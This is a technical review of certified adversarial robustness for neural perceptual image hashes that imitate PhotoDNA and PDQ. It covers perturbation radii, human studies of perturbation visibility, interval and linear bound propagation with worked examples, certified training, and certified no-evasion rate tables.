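Yang and colleagues justify their radii only by calling them "commonly adopted". That is a fair description for l-infinity on photographs, since earlier classifier research has used 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

Classifier papers customarily test MNIST at l-infinity radii of 0.2 to 0.3, because its nearly binary images stay readable under large changes. Yang and colleagues use l-infinity radii of at most 8/255 on MNIST, about a tenth of 0.3. At 8/255, they certify 99.90% of the digit images for their most robustly trained network, but this figure isn't comparable to certified results for MNIST classifiers at 0.3.

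The paper gives no source for its l2 grid of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. There are at least three possible origins, all conjectural.

The grid may have been chosen in response to the attack on PDQ by Jain and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues cite as needing an l2 radius of only 0.10. But that figure is per-pixel and corresponds to a plain l2 radius of about 11 on a COCO thumbnail, so a grid of plain l2 radii around 0.10 is far too small to cover the attack.

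The radius 0.15 may also come from certified training, where 36/255, a slightly smaller value, is customary. But then one would expect to see 36/255 itself, since using the same radius makes results comparable.

Or the researchers may have picked a range in which their networks behave differently. The certified no-evasion rate of the undefended COCO network falls from 96.59% at 0.05 to zero at 0.2, so the grid runs from a radius that is easy to certify to one that can't be certified without special training. This seems the most likely of the three explanations, because it needs no outside source and also fits the l-infinity grid, where the rate falls from 97.40% at 1/255 to zero at 4/255. The evidence is circumstantial, though, since most researchers would choose to show a range over which results change.

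### Should hash evaluations share the classifiers' radii?

The main argument for a shared convention is that it makes results comparable. Zhang and colleagues, for example, report raising certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 33.30% to 40.06%, and the two figures can be compared because both refer to the same images at a radius of 8/255. Yang and colleagues make a similar case for testing a fixed list of everyday edits such as rotation and compression. They admit that no list can represent all real edits, but consider a predefined one necessary for comparison.

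A convention also makes it harder to pick a flattering radius. On COCO, the adversarially trained comparison network in *CertPHash* has a certified no-evasion rate of 97.44% at 2/255, 40.66% at 4/255 and 0.01% at 8/255. An evaluator who reported only one radius could make this network look very good or very bad.

Even at the same radius, results for different tasks aren't directly comparable. At 8/255, the best COCO network in *CertPHash* has a certified no-evasion rate of 100%, while the best CIFAR-10 classifier of Zhang and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 40.06%. This doesn't make the hash network two and a half times as robust, because the hash only has to stay within its match threshold, while the classifier has to name the right class. A shared radius helps readers compare hash networks with one another if the images, their size and the threshold are also the same.

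One objection to the customary radii is that results depend on the exact number more than its origins justify. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) describes the threat model behind defences of this kind as "often arbitrary", and notes that performance can collapse just beyond the radius used in training. Madry and colleagues saw such a drop on MNIST shortly after 0.3. The certified results in *CertPHash* show that the drop varies between networks. A COCO network trained at 1/255 still has a certified no-evasion rate of 79.51% at 8/255. A digit network trained at the same radius falls from 85.75% at 4/255 to zero at 8/255, so whether it appears robust depends on which of those two radii is customary.

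Hashing also differs from classification in that it has no classes, so class separation can't set an upper limit on the radius as it does for classifiers. The closest equivalent is the distance between two images that should not match. Photographs of different scenes nearly always differ by far more than 16 grey levels somewhere, so the l-infinity boxes of radius 8/255 around them don't overlap, and this test would permit much larger radii. The test gives no clear answer for two consecutive frames of a video, because people may disagree about whether those should match.

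Someone who uploads a known illegal image needs it to remain recognisable to the people who want it, but may not mind visible noise. Classifier researchers usually assume that the adversary must keep the change invisible, which is therefore doubtful for evasion. A limit of eight grey levels could exclude changes that a real uploader would be willing to make. Yang and colleagues allow for this in their attack tests by limiting the adversary by the number of queries and by similarity to the original image, instead of by a fixed radius.

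Invisibility matters more in collision than in evasion, at least if the adversary wants other people to share the altered picture without suspecting anything. The two attacks also do different kinds of harm, which is a reason to consider a separate radius for each. Zhang and Evans argue that only some of a classifier's mistakes are useful to an adversary, and they train networks to guard against those. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, this training cut the share of frog pictures not proven safe from being classified as birds from 19.90% to 1.20%. They kept the radius fixed and weighted mistakes differently, but the same reasoning applies to the radius.

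Comparability is a good reason to report results at 8/255, but it does not show that someone trying to evade a hash filter will keep each pixel change within eight grey levels.

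## How visible the perturbations are

An l-infinity radius of 8/255 lets each pixel value change by at most 8 grey levels, but it does not measure how visible the change is to people. Several groups of researchers have therefore shown people perturbed pictures, mostly at l-infinity radii between 1/255 and 16/255, and asked what they noticed.

### Asking people to spot the change

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) reports the survey whose perturbation sizes most closely match the radii in *CertPHash*. Redgrave and Czajka recruited 330 people through Prolific, an online study platform, and showed them photographs of birds at 224×224 pixels. The instructions paired a clean picture with one at 8/255, and then a clean picture with one at 1/255 to warn that the task could be hard. Each person then judged ten photographs,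 each shown clean and at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, for a total of 50 images.

Participants almost always missed the smallest perturbations. At 4/255 they recognised most of the perturbed images, and at 8/255 they recognised over 80%. Redgrave and Czajka suggest that changes of 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as successful attacks.

A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, because someone who calls every picture perturbed detects 100% of the perturbed ones. The paper charts false alarms on clean birds but does not discuss them. They were probably rare, since people seldom flagged pictures perturbed at 1/255 and had no reason to flag clean ones more often.

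The survey probably made alterations easier to detect than they would be for someone who comes across an altered picture online. Participants knew what to look for and saw each photograph five times, so they could compare versions from memory.

A test in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) found much lower rates. Participants labelled 50 images, half of them perturbed by M-Attack-V2. They identified 27.4% of the perturbed images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. They also made more mistakes on the clean images when the radius was 8/255, so some of the 27.4% may be guesses.

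A third study, *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), adds noise to portrait photographs so that others cannot easily train an image generator on them. Its user study used 30 pairs of original and perturbed faces at each radius. The score, which is higher when people can tell the faces apart more easily, was −0.39 at 4/255 (which the paper describes as chance level), 0.28 at 8/255 and 1.23 at 16/255.

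In all three studies, larger perturbations were easier to see, but the radius at which they became visible differed. People spotted most of the altered bird images at 4/255, could not pick out the altered face images at that radius, and missed most of the M-Attack-V2 images even at 16/255.

This is partly because the pattern of the change matters as well as its size. A second test of M-Attack-V2 compared four methods at a radius of 16/255. Ten participants each saw 40 perturbed images, ten from each method. The experimenters told them that exactly half were perturbed and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. Participants picked 84% of the images from one method, 54% from another, and about 30% from each of the other two. Because everyone had to pick half the images, the rates average about 50% by design, so they rank the methods but do not measure detection. Still, the rates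 differ so much at the same radius that the radius can't be a measure of visibility.

People also differ in how readily they suspect that an image has been altered. Panebianco et al. (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, surveyed 127 people about images with an l-infinity radius of 0.05, or about 13 grey levels. Those who had never heard of adversarial examples were more suspicious than those who had. Answers to a yes-or-no question depend both on how visible a change is and on how willing people are to report one. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for such studies, instead asks participants to rate how strongly each image has been modified, and includes attention checks to catch careless answers.

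### Influence on judgement

A perturbation can also affect people's choices without changing what they think the picture shows. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two versions of the same photograph, with no time limit. In one experiment, with 389 participants, each version carried a perturbation that pushed neural networks towards a different wrong class. Participants might see two pictures of an omelette and have to say which looked more like a cat.

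At a radius of 2/255, people agreed with the networks on 52% of trials, compared with the 50% expected if the perturbations had no effect on them. The effect grew with the radius, up to 16/255, the largest tested. A neural network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations agreed on 85.3% of trials at 2/255.

Google DeepMind (2024), where many of the researchers worked, reports that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. This suggests, but does not prove, that the perturbations influenced them without their awareness. Participants were not asked to detect the perturbations, and some may have noticed a difference between the side-by-side versions without knowing what it meant.

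An effect of two percentage points hardly matters for a single picture. Participants who had to name what a single perturbed image showed made relatively few mistakes, even at 16/255. The experiments thus suggest that changes of two grey levels can affect human vision, but that people still recognise what is in the picture.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes a possible exception. He showed a lecture audience two pictures that had been perturbed within 8/255 and had fooled an unusually robust classifier, and gave them a short list of classes to choose from. Most of the audience agreed with the classifier's wrong answers, calling a house a road and the sea a mountain. The demonstration was informal and the images were hand-picked. They also had little detail to begin with if they came from CIFAR-100,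 the dataset of 32×32-pixel pictures on which Fort tested the classifier. The result is still evidence against the assumption that a change within 8/255 can never alter what people see.

### Similarity scores

Since human studies are slow and expensive, most papers report automatic scores instead. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images window by window. For each small window it calculates

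SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂))

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightnesses in the two images, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances, and σ₁₂ is the covariance, which is high when light and dark areas coincide. The constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero and are usually about 6.5 and 58.5 for pixel values from 0 to 255. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

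Moving every pixel in a window up or down by 8 grey levels at random adds 64 to the variance but leaves the average and the covariance nearly unchanged. In a perfectly flat window, such as a clear sky, SSIM falls to 58.5/(58.5 + 64) ≈ 0.48. In a hedge whose brightness has a standard deviation of 40 levels, it falls only to 0.98. Brightening a mid-grey window evenly by 8 levels gives an SSIM of 0.998. All three changes have the same l-infinity norm, l2 norm and PSNR, but SSIM is much lower for the grainy sky, which most viewers would also distinguish from the other two.

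LPIPS passes both images through a neural network trained to recognise objects and compares the activations in several layers. The weights used in the comparison were learned from people's judgements of which images look more alike. Identical images score 0, and less similar images score higher.

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi et al., 2026) reports both scores for perturbations at 8/255. The study tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and included two harmless edits for comparison. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker et al., 2025) gives values at 8/255 and two larger radii for a collection of perturbed 256×256-pixel images that tests detectors of AI-generated images.

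| Change | Measured by | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG at quality 95 | Khanmohammadi and colleagues | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Two-pixel crop, resized back | Khanmohammadi and colleagues | 0.074 | 0.696 |
| Perturbation at 8/255 | Khanmohammadi and colleagues | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Perturbation at 8/255 | Eddoubi and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| Perturbation at 16/255 | Eddoubi and colleagues | 0.24 | 0.63 |
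| Perturbation at 32/255 | Eddoubi and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.47 |

A perturbation at 8/255 has about the same LPIPS as a two-pixel crop and eleven times that of high-quality JPEG compression. Khanmohammadi and colleagues call it small but do not claim it is invisible, because it can be seen on close inspection in a minority of images. Their results vary widely between images: the highest LPIPS was 0.385, and the lowest SSIM was 0.666. In the *RAID* images at 8/255, the standard deviation of LPIPS is 0.07, almost as large as the mean.

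Eddoubi and colleagues also decline to call their perturbations imperceptible. They argue that both scores measure a distance between images, so a low LPIPS shows that the measured distortion is small, not that people can't see it.

Some papers do use such a threshold. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* cites an earlier study for the claim that people cannot perceive changes with a PSNR above 40 dB and an SSIM above 0.985. It reports that its images at 2/255 pass both limits. Any perturbation within 2/255 has a PSNR of at least 42.1 dB, so the PSNR check could not have failed. The high-quality JPEG copies in the table have an SSIM of 0.967, so the SSIM limit would class them as visibly altered. The pictures and the exact SSIM settings may differ between the two papers, which is a reason not to treat 0.985 as a general threshold.

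SSIM is also a poor measure of edits that move things. It rates the two-pixel crop, which few people would notice, as a much larger change than a perturbation at 8/255. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) measured an average SSIM of about 0.38 to 0.39 for a set of ordinary edits, including compression, blur, colour changes, small shifts and mirroring. That is lower than the 0.47 for perturbations at 32/255 in *RAID*, although the edited images still clearly show the same thing. The average for unrelated pictures was 0.001.

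### Why one radius can be visible or invisible

Texture hides changes, as the example of the sky and the hedge shows. Visibility also depends on where viewers look. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) allows changes of 20/255 in the background of a picture but only 4/255 in the foreground, on the grounds that viewers pay less attention to the background. A single l-infinity radius sets the same limit for both areas.

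Placement can matter even more for changes confined to a small area. In *IAP* (2025), 28 participants with a background in machine learning detected 94.5% of the patches added to images by an ordinary method, but only 4.2% of those placed and adjusted to be inconspicuous.

How visible a perturbation is also depends on how it lines up with the picture. In one experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues compared a perturbed photograph with a copy that had the same perturbation mirrored left to right. Mirroring only rearranges the changes, so it preserves every norm in this report, apart from small losses where pixel values are clipped at 0 or 255. In a separate check, people still saw more distortion in the images with the unmirrored perturbation.

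How people perceive a perturbation also depends on the network used to generate it. Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations at 16/255 from convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbourhoods, and self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of it directly. Participants judged the images made with the self-attention networks to be more like the target class. Those perturbations contained more edges, often along outlines in the original picture. Redgrave and Czajka made their bird pictures with two networks, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, but do not report whether people detected one kind more easily.

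Viewing distance and enlargement determine how fine a pattern appears. People see patterns best at a few light-dark cycles per degree of the visual field, and their sensitivity drops steeply for finer ones. On a monitor with pixels 0.25 mm wide, seen from half a metre, one degree covers about 35 pixels. The finest possible checkerboard, which alternates from pixel to pixel, then has about 17 cycles per degree. From a metre away it has about 35 and is very hard to see. Enlarging the picture fourfold at half a metre reduces this to about 4 cycles per degree, where the eye is far more sensitive.

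The 64×64 thumbnails in *CertPHash* are 16 mm wide at their original size on a monitor with 0.25 mm pixels. Anyone who wants to inspect one will enlarge it, which makes the perturbation coarser and easier to see. Results from human studies at 224×224 or 256×256 pixels may therefore not apply to thumbnails.

Displays add another source of variation, because the change in light from a given change in grey level depends on the starting value. On a display that follows the common power curve with an exponent of 2.2, adding 8 grey levels raises the light output by 49% at a dark value of 40, 14% at a mid-grey value of 128, and 8% at a bright value of 220. The change in the shadows is the most conspicuous in a dark room, but reflections on the screen can hide it in a bright one.

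### Everyday edits with large norms

Norms can also overestimate visibility, since people barely notice some edits that lie far outside the usual radii. *CertPHash* and the studies above do not give the l2 or l-infinity sizes of ordinary compression and resizing, but simple examples show the rough scale.

JPEG compression splits an image into blocks of 8×8 pixels and applies a discrete cosine transform to each. It then rounds every coefficient to a multiple of a step size, with larger steps at lower quality settings. If the step is 4 for all coefficients, the three colour channels are treated as if compressed separately, and the rounding errors are spread evenly between −2 and +2, then the root mean square (RMS) error is 4/√12, or about 1.15. The transform preserves lengths, so the RMS change in pixel values is the same. Rounding the pixels back to whole grey levels raises it to about 1.19.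 On a 64×64 colour thumbnail, this gives an l2 norm of about 0.52. The largest change to a single value would typically be about 5 grey levels.

Such a JPEG copy fits within the l-infinity radius of 8/255, but its l2 distance from the original is more than twice the largest l2 radius, 0.2. Even with the finest step size, 1, the l2 norm would be about 0.13. These are estimates, and the error in real pictures can be smaller or larger. Rounding changes little in smooth areas, where many coefficients are close to zero, but real JPEG files usually store colour more coarsely than brightness, which adds to the error.

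People tolerate much stronger compression. *RECAP* (2026), which tests vision-language models on degraded images, describes JPEG artefacts as near-imperceptible at quality 70, subtle at quality 30 and pronounced at quality 10. These are the researchers' own descriptions, not results of a viewing test.

In a thumbnail with two flat areas that differ by 100 grey levels and meet at a vertical edge, shifting the picture sideways by one pixel changes one pixel in each of the 64 rows. This affects all three colours, so 192 values change by 100 levels each. Halving the picture's width by averaging neighbouring pixels and then enlarging it again blurs the edge. If the edge falls between the two pixels of an averaged pair, both change by 50 levels.

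| Edit to a 64×64 colour thumbnail | l-infinity norm, in grey levels | l2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG with a step size of 4 | about 5 | 0.52 |
| Brightening everything by 10 levels | 10 | 4.35 |
| Halving the width and enlarging again | 50 | 3.84 |
| Shifting sideways by one pixel | 100 | 5.43 |
| Largest radii in *CertPHash*, for comparison | 8 | 0.20 |

The shift has an l2 norm 27 times the largest radius, yet hardly anyone would notice it without switching between the two versions. The exact norm will differ for real photographs because they have many edges of varying contrast.

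Brightening a whole thumbnail by 8 grey levels gives an l2 norm of 3.48, and most viewers would see nothing wrong. Writing a word in a plain sky by brightening 5% of the pixels by 8 levels gives the same l-infinity norm and a smaller l2 norm of 0.78. But the word is much easier to see, because it has edges and the surrounding sky serves as a reference.

### What can be inferred for the l2 radii

None of these human studies tests l2 radii of 0.05 to 0.2, so any statement about their visibility is an inference.

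A perturbation of a COCO thumbnail with an l2 radius of 0.2 is very probably invisible if it is spread out. If values change in whole grey levels, this radius allows a one-level change in about a fifth of them. Such a perturbation lies within the l-infinity radius of 1/255. Participants in the bird survey almost always missed the change at that radius, even though every value could have changed by one level. The PSNR is at least 54.9 dB, far above the suggested visibility limit of 40 dB.

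Whether viewers would notice concentrated changes is less certain. The same l2 radius is enough to brighten a 5×5 square by five levels, or a single pixel by 29 levels in each colour. A viewer might well spot either change in a plain sky on an enlarged thumbnail. On a handwritten digit, a radius of 0.2 can turn one black background pixel dark grey (value 51), which may show up as a speck. PSNR doesn't distinguish concentrated changes from spread-out ones because it averages over the whole image.

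The l2 radii in *CertPHash* cover mostly invisible changes, but a change within the radius can still be visible. The radii also exclude many invisible changes, such as those in many JPEG copies.

### Whether a norm ball can stand for "looks the same"

Clements and Lao argue in *In Pursuit of Preserving the Fidelity of Adversarial Images* that lp distances often fail to capture perceived similarity, and that attacks on defended networks can therefore severely degrade images. Researchers such as Zhang and Evans use these distances anyway.

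A good defence of this practice is that a norm ball need not contain every image that looks the same as the original. If every image inside the ball does look the same, any failure there is a real failure. A hash that loses its match when pixel values change by a single level is unreliable, however well it copes with shifts and crops. A proof for the ball rules out such failures, and other tests can cover edits outside it. The defence also applies to collisions, since a harmless picture that still looks like itself after a perturbation should not start to match a known illegal one.

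This defence claims only that the ball is a subset of the changes that look the same, so leaving out one-pixel shifts and small changes in brightness doesn't count against it. Visible changes inside the ball are a more serious problem. If "looks the same" means that people can't tell the copy from the original, the bird survey supports the defence at 1/255 but contradicts it at 8/255, where people recognised over 80% of the perturbed images as perturbed.

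This standard is too strict for image hashing, however, because platforms want to match copies with logos and heavy compression, even though anybody can tell them from the original. The standard should be whether people would still recognise the same picture, and nearly every image within 8/255 of the original meets it. In Veerabadran and colleagues' study, people who named single images made few mistakes at twice that radius. Fort's two pictures may be exceptions, but they concern what a picture appears to show, and a viewer with the original at hand might still recognise an altered copy.

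The subset defence therefore justifies 8/255 better for hashing than under the usual assumption that the change is invisible. It would also justify larger radii, since people still recognise pictures after changes much larger than 8/255.

Redgrave and Czajka consider small perturbations more dangerous than large ones, especially where a human operator could spot a visible anomaly. That reasoning does not apply to evading a hash filter, because an image that evades the filter produces no match for an operator to review. Even an obvious perturbation may therefore succeed.

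## Certifying a radius by bound propagation

Whether or not people can see a perturbation, a certificate has to cover every perturbation within the radius. To achieve this, Yang and colleagues use bound propagation, which passes a whole range of images through the network at once. A check for evasion has four steps:

1. **Input range.** At an l-infinity radius of ε, each pixel value becomes an interval that reaches ε to either side.
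2. **Layers.** The verifier, the program that carries out the proof, works through the network layer by layer. For every number that a layer computes, it finds a guaranteed lowest and highest value.
3. **Output range.** After the last layer, every number in the hash has such a range.
4. **Comparison.** For each number in the hash, the verifier takes the largest possible distance from the value for the unperturbed image, and it adds these distances up. If the total is at most the match threshold Δ, no perturbation within the radius can break the match.

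### A two-pixel example

Take an image with two pixels, x₁ = 110 and x₂ = 100, and a small network that turns it into a hash of one number. The first layer computes two values:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 200

z₂ = x₁ − x₂

A ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, then replaces negative values with zero, which gives h₁ = max(z₁, 0) and h₂ = max(z₂, 0). The second layer combines the results:

hash = 50 + h₁ − h₂

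For this image z₁ and z₂ are both 10, so the hash is 50. Let the match threshold be 10.

At an l-infinity radius of 2 grey levels, x₁ lies between 108 and 112 and x₂ between 98 and 102. So z₁ ranges from 108 + 98 − 200 = 6 to 112 + 102 − 200 = 14, and z₂ ranges from 108 − 102 = 6 to 112 − 98 = 14. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLU changes nothing. The hash then lies between 50 + 6 − 14 = 42 and 50 + 14 − 6 = 58. It moves by at most 8, which is within the threshold, so the match is certified.

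At double the radius, z₁ and z₂ each range from 2 to 18, and the hash ranges from 34 to 66. The bound is now 16, which exceeds the threshold, so there is no certificate.

But no perturbation at this radius breaks the match either. As long as z₁ and z₂ are positive, the formula simplifies to

hash = 50 + (x₁ + x₂ − 200) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂ − 150

The first pixel cancels out. The second pixel can move by 4 levels, so the hash moves by at most 8. The interval calculation reached 66 by combining the highest z₁, which needs x₁ = 114, with the lowest z₂, which needs x₁ = 106, but no image can have both values of x₁.

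An image without a certificate may still be safe. *Double Down on Defense*, which certifies radii by a different method, likewise notes that the hash may stay robust beyond those radii, but without a guarantee.

This method is called interval bound propagation (IBP). Yang and colleagues illustrate it with a network that has one value per layer and weights of 2, 3 and 4, where an input between −1 and 2 gives an output between 0 and 48. These bounds are exact because the input reaches the output by only one path, so the calculation can't use different values for the same pixel on different paths. In a real hash network, each pixel reaches the output by many paths, so the bounds may not be exact.

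### Linear bounds

CROWN, the other method that Yang and colleagues use, tracks how each value depends on the pixels. It places two linear functions of the pixels around the network's output, one never above it and one never below it, and only then applies the limit on how far the pixels can move. In the example at radius 4, both functions are 2x₂ − 150. CROWN finds the true worst case of 8 and certifies the match, which the intervals failed to do.

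It gets harder when a ReLU might or might not cut off a value. At radius 6, z₁ and z₂ each range from −2 to 22, so the graph of the ReLU has a kink inside the range, and no single straight line can follow it. CROWN puts one line above the graph and one below. For a value z that ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, these are

max(z, 0) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

max(z, 0) ≥ αz, for any α from 0 to 1

To find the highest possible hash, the verifier needs the upper line for h₁ and the lower line for h₂, because h₂ enters with a minus sign. With α = 1 and δ₁ and δ₂ for the changes to the two pixels, this gives

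hash ≤ 50 + (22/24)(z₁ + 2) − z₂ ≈ 51 − 0.083δ₁ + 1.917δ₂

The right-hand side is largest when δ₁ = −6 and δ₂ = 6, where it equals 63. By symmetry, its lowest value is 37, so the bound on the change is 13. The true worst case is a change of 12, which occurs when brightening only the second pixel by 6 levels gives a hash of 62.

| l-infinity radius, in grey levels | Interval bound | Linear bound | True largest change |
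|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 22 | 13 | 12 |

At a threshold of 10, the match actually breaks at radius 6, and neither method certifies that radius. The match would hold at a threshold of 12.5, but the linear bound of 13 would still be too loose to prove it.

Linear bounds take more computation than intervals but are usually tighter. A verifier can tighten them further by searching for the best slopes α, or by treating the two sides of a kink as separate cases. The certified no-evasion rate (CNER) therefore depends partly on the verifier, and a better verifier can raise it without any change to the network.

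### The worst change in each norm

CROWN's last step maximizes a linear function over all permitted perturbations. A perturbation δ changes the function by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_dδ_d, where each weight measures how strongly the function depends on the corresponding pixel value.

With an l-infinity radius of ε, every pixel value can move by ε regardless of the others. The worst perturbation raises the values that have positive weights and lowers those that have negative ones, so each weight contributes its absolute size:

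largest change = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

This sum of absolute values is the l1 norm of the weights.

With an l2 radius, the pixel values share one allowance. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the change to ‖w‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂, and a perturbation proportional to the weights reaches that limit:

largest change = ε√(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²) = ε‖w‖₂

Mathematicians call the l1 norm the dual of the l-infinity norm, and the l2 norm its own dual.

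If a linear function has weights 3 and −4, the worst perturbation at an l-infinity radius of 1 is (+1, −1), which changes the function's value by 7. At an l2 radius of 1, the worst perturbation is (+0.6, −0.8), which changes the value by 5. A hash that averages 784 pixels has 784 weights of 1/784. Their l1 norm is 1 and their l2 norm is 1/28, so the hash's l2 certificate is 28 times as large as its l-infinity certificate.

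Interval bounds can use the l2 rule only in the first layer. After that, the verifier keeps a range for each value but not the constraint that a single perturbation within the radius must produce all of them. In the two-pixel network, the weights of z₁ and z₂ each have an l2 norm of √2. At an l2 radius of 4 grey levels, each value can therefore move by about 5.7, and intervals give a bound of 11.3 on the hash. But the perturbation that raises z₁ most brightens both pixels, while the one that lowers z₂ most darkens the first and brightens the second. The interval calculation combines these two effects even though no single perturbation can produce both. The linear bound considers one perturbation for the whole network, finds that the worst case puts the full radius on the second pixel, and gives the correct answer of 8.

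### Training on the bound

Verifying an ordinary network with these methods usually produces bounds too loose to be of use. The *CertPHash* networks have good certificates because their training made the bounds small. Yang and colleagues compare them with two other kinds of network:

- **BasePHash**, the ordinary network, learns only to reproduce the hashes of PhotoDNA or PDQ.
- **AdvPHash**, the adversarially trained network, also sees perturbed images during training. An attack supplies the perturbations.

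An attack finds a bad perturbation but perhaps not the worst one, so training against it reduces a lower bound on the possible damage. This training does nothing to narrow the gap between that lower bound and the upper bound a verifier can prove. The guide *Certified Adversarial Training* describes the alternative of training on the verified upper bound.

Yang and colleagues do this with an evasion loss, a number that the training tries to make small. It is an upper bound on

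the average over training images of max ‖f(T(x) + δ) − y‖₁, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the network, ε is the training radius, and y is the hash that PhotoDNA or PDQ gives the image x. T(x) is x after up to two random everyday edits, such as rotation, cropping or JPEG compression; half the time, T makes no edit. The network therefore learns to map an edited and perturbed copy to the original's hash. A separate loss keeps the hashes of different images apart.

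The evasion loss measures distance from the target hash y, whereas a certificate concerns distance from the network's own hash of the clean image. If every permitted version of an image, including the clean one, has a hash within 900 of y, then by the triangle inequality each of those hashes is within 1,800 of the clean image's hash. So an unedited image has a certificate at the training radius once its loss falls below half the match threshold.

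Training at the full radius from the start would go badly. The ranges can widen at every layer, so an untrained network may have enormous output ranges. The quickest way to shrink them is to make the network ignore its input, and a hash that is the same for every image can never be evaded but is useless. The training therefore starts with a radius of zero and raises it gradually:

| Images | Epochs at radius zero | Epochs of increase | Epochs at the full radius | Total |
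|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 2 | 80 | 78 | 160 |
| MNIST | 1 | 20 | 49 | 70 |

For a COCO network with a final radius of 8/255, the radius grows by an average of a tenth of a grey level per epoch (one pass through the training images). The sample log in Yang and colleagues' appendix comes from a short test run and begins with a radius of 0.00000048, about a ten-thousandth of a grey level.

During the increase, the training also penalises ranges that widen too much between layers and a large imbalance between the values that the ReLUs pass and those they cut off. The weight of these penalties falls to zero by the end of the increase. The penalties also help in ordinary use. With them, the share of horizontally flipped COCO images that the network recognised rose by 50%, and the share of cropped ones by 20%.

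Certified training is slower than ordinary training but no slower than adversarial training. On COCO, training took 21,249 seconds (just under six hours) for the certified network, 23,406 for the adversarially trained one and 4,214 for the ordinary one. Once trained, the certified network computes a hash as fast as an ordinary network of the same design.

### Certified no-evasion rates

The COCO networks imitate PhotoDNA and the MNIST networks imitate PDQ. Yang and colleagues verified each on 10,000 test images, so a rate of 0.01% means one image. For the l-infinity norm they report these certified no-evasion rates:

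| Images | Network | Training radius | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | BasePHash | none | 97.40% | 57.28% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| COCO | AdvPHash | 8/255 | 99.96% | 97.44% | 40.66% | 0.01% |
| COCO | CertPHash | 1/255 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 93.93% | 79.51% |
| COCO | CertPHash | 2/255 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 96.14% |
| COCO | CertPHash | 8/255 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
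| MNIST | BasePHash | none | 3.66% | 2.43% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| MNIST | AdvPHash | 8/255 | 100.00% | 99.83% | 0.18% | 0.00% |
| MNIST | CertPHash | 1/255 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 85.75% | 0.00% |
| MNIST | CertPHash | 2/255 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 91.68% | 0.00% |
| MNIST | CertPHash | 8/255 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 99.90% |

They trained a separate set of networks for the l2 norm:

| Images | Network | Training radius | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
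|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | BasePHash | none | 96.59% | 26.37% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| COCO | AdvPHash | 0.15 | 98.85% | 95.43% | 52.64% | 0.00% |
| COCO | CertPHash | 0.05 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 99.72% | 98.46% |
| COCO | CertPHash | 0.1 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 99.98% | 99.50% |
| COCO | CertPHash | 0.15 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| MNIST | BasePHash | none | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
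| MNIST | AdvPHash | 0.15 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| MNIST | CertPHash | 0.05 | 100.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| MNIST | CertPHash | 0.1 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 83.57% |
| MNIST | CertPHash | 0.15 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |

The paper's text differs from its table in two places. The text reports a 0% rate for AdvPHash on COCO at l2 0.15, but the table lists 52.64%, with the rate reaching zero only at 0.2. The text also describes the CertPHash rates as consistently at least 99.9%, but several are lower and five are zero.

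Certified training works by this measure. At 8/255, certified training at that radius gives all 10,000 COCO images a certificate, compared with one image under adversarial training and none under ordinary training. Evasion can still be hard when images have no certificate. On the ordinary COCO network, the attacks that Yang and colleagues ran had an average l2 norm more than 18 times the radius at which the last certificate disappears.

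### Up to the training radius

The CertPHash rates hardly vary when the verification radius is no larger than the training radius. Of the 26 such combinations in the two tables, 25 have a rate of 100% and the other has a rate of 99.90%. A further experiment, on sexually explicit pictures with networks trained at 1/255 and 8/255, adds five combinations, all at 100%.

This is good news for users, but it means the grid can't rank these networks. The COCO network trained at 8/255 has a rate of 100% in all four columns, and a second network with the same row might be barely certified at 8/255 or certified far beyond it. A proof for a larger ball also covers every smaller ball inside it, so once a network reaches 100% at 8/255, its rates at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 add no information.

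Each certificate covers only the ball around one image, so a rate of 100% on 10,000 test images does not prove robustness for the next one. For evasion, the ball is centred on the known illegal image, which the organisation that computes the hash already has. The organisation could run the verifier on each image it adds to the database to learn which entries have a certificate, instead of relying on an average over COCO photographs.

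### Beyond the training radius

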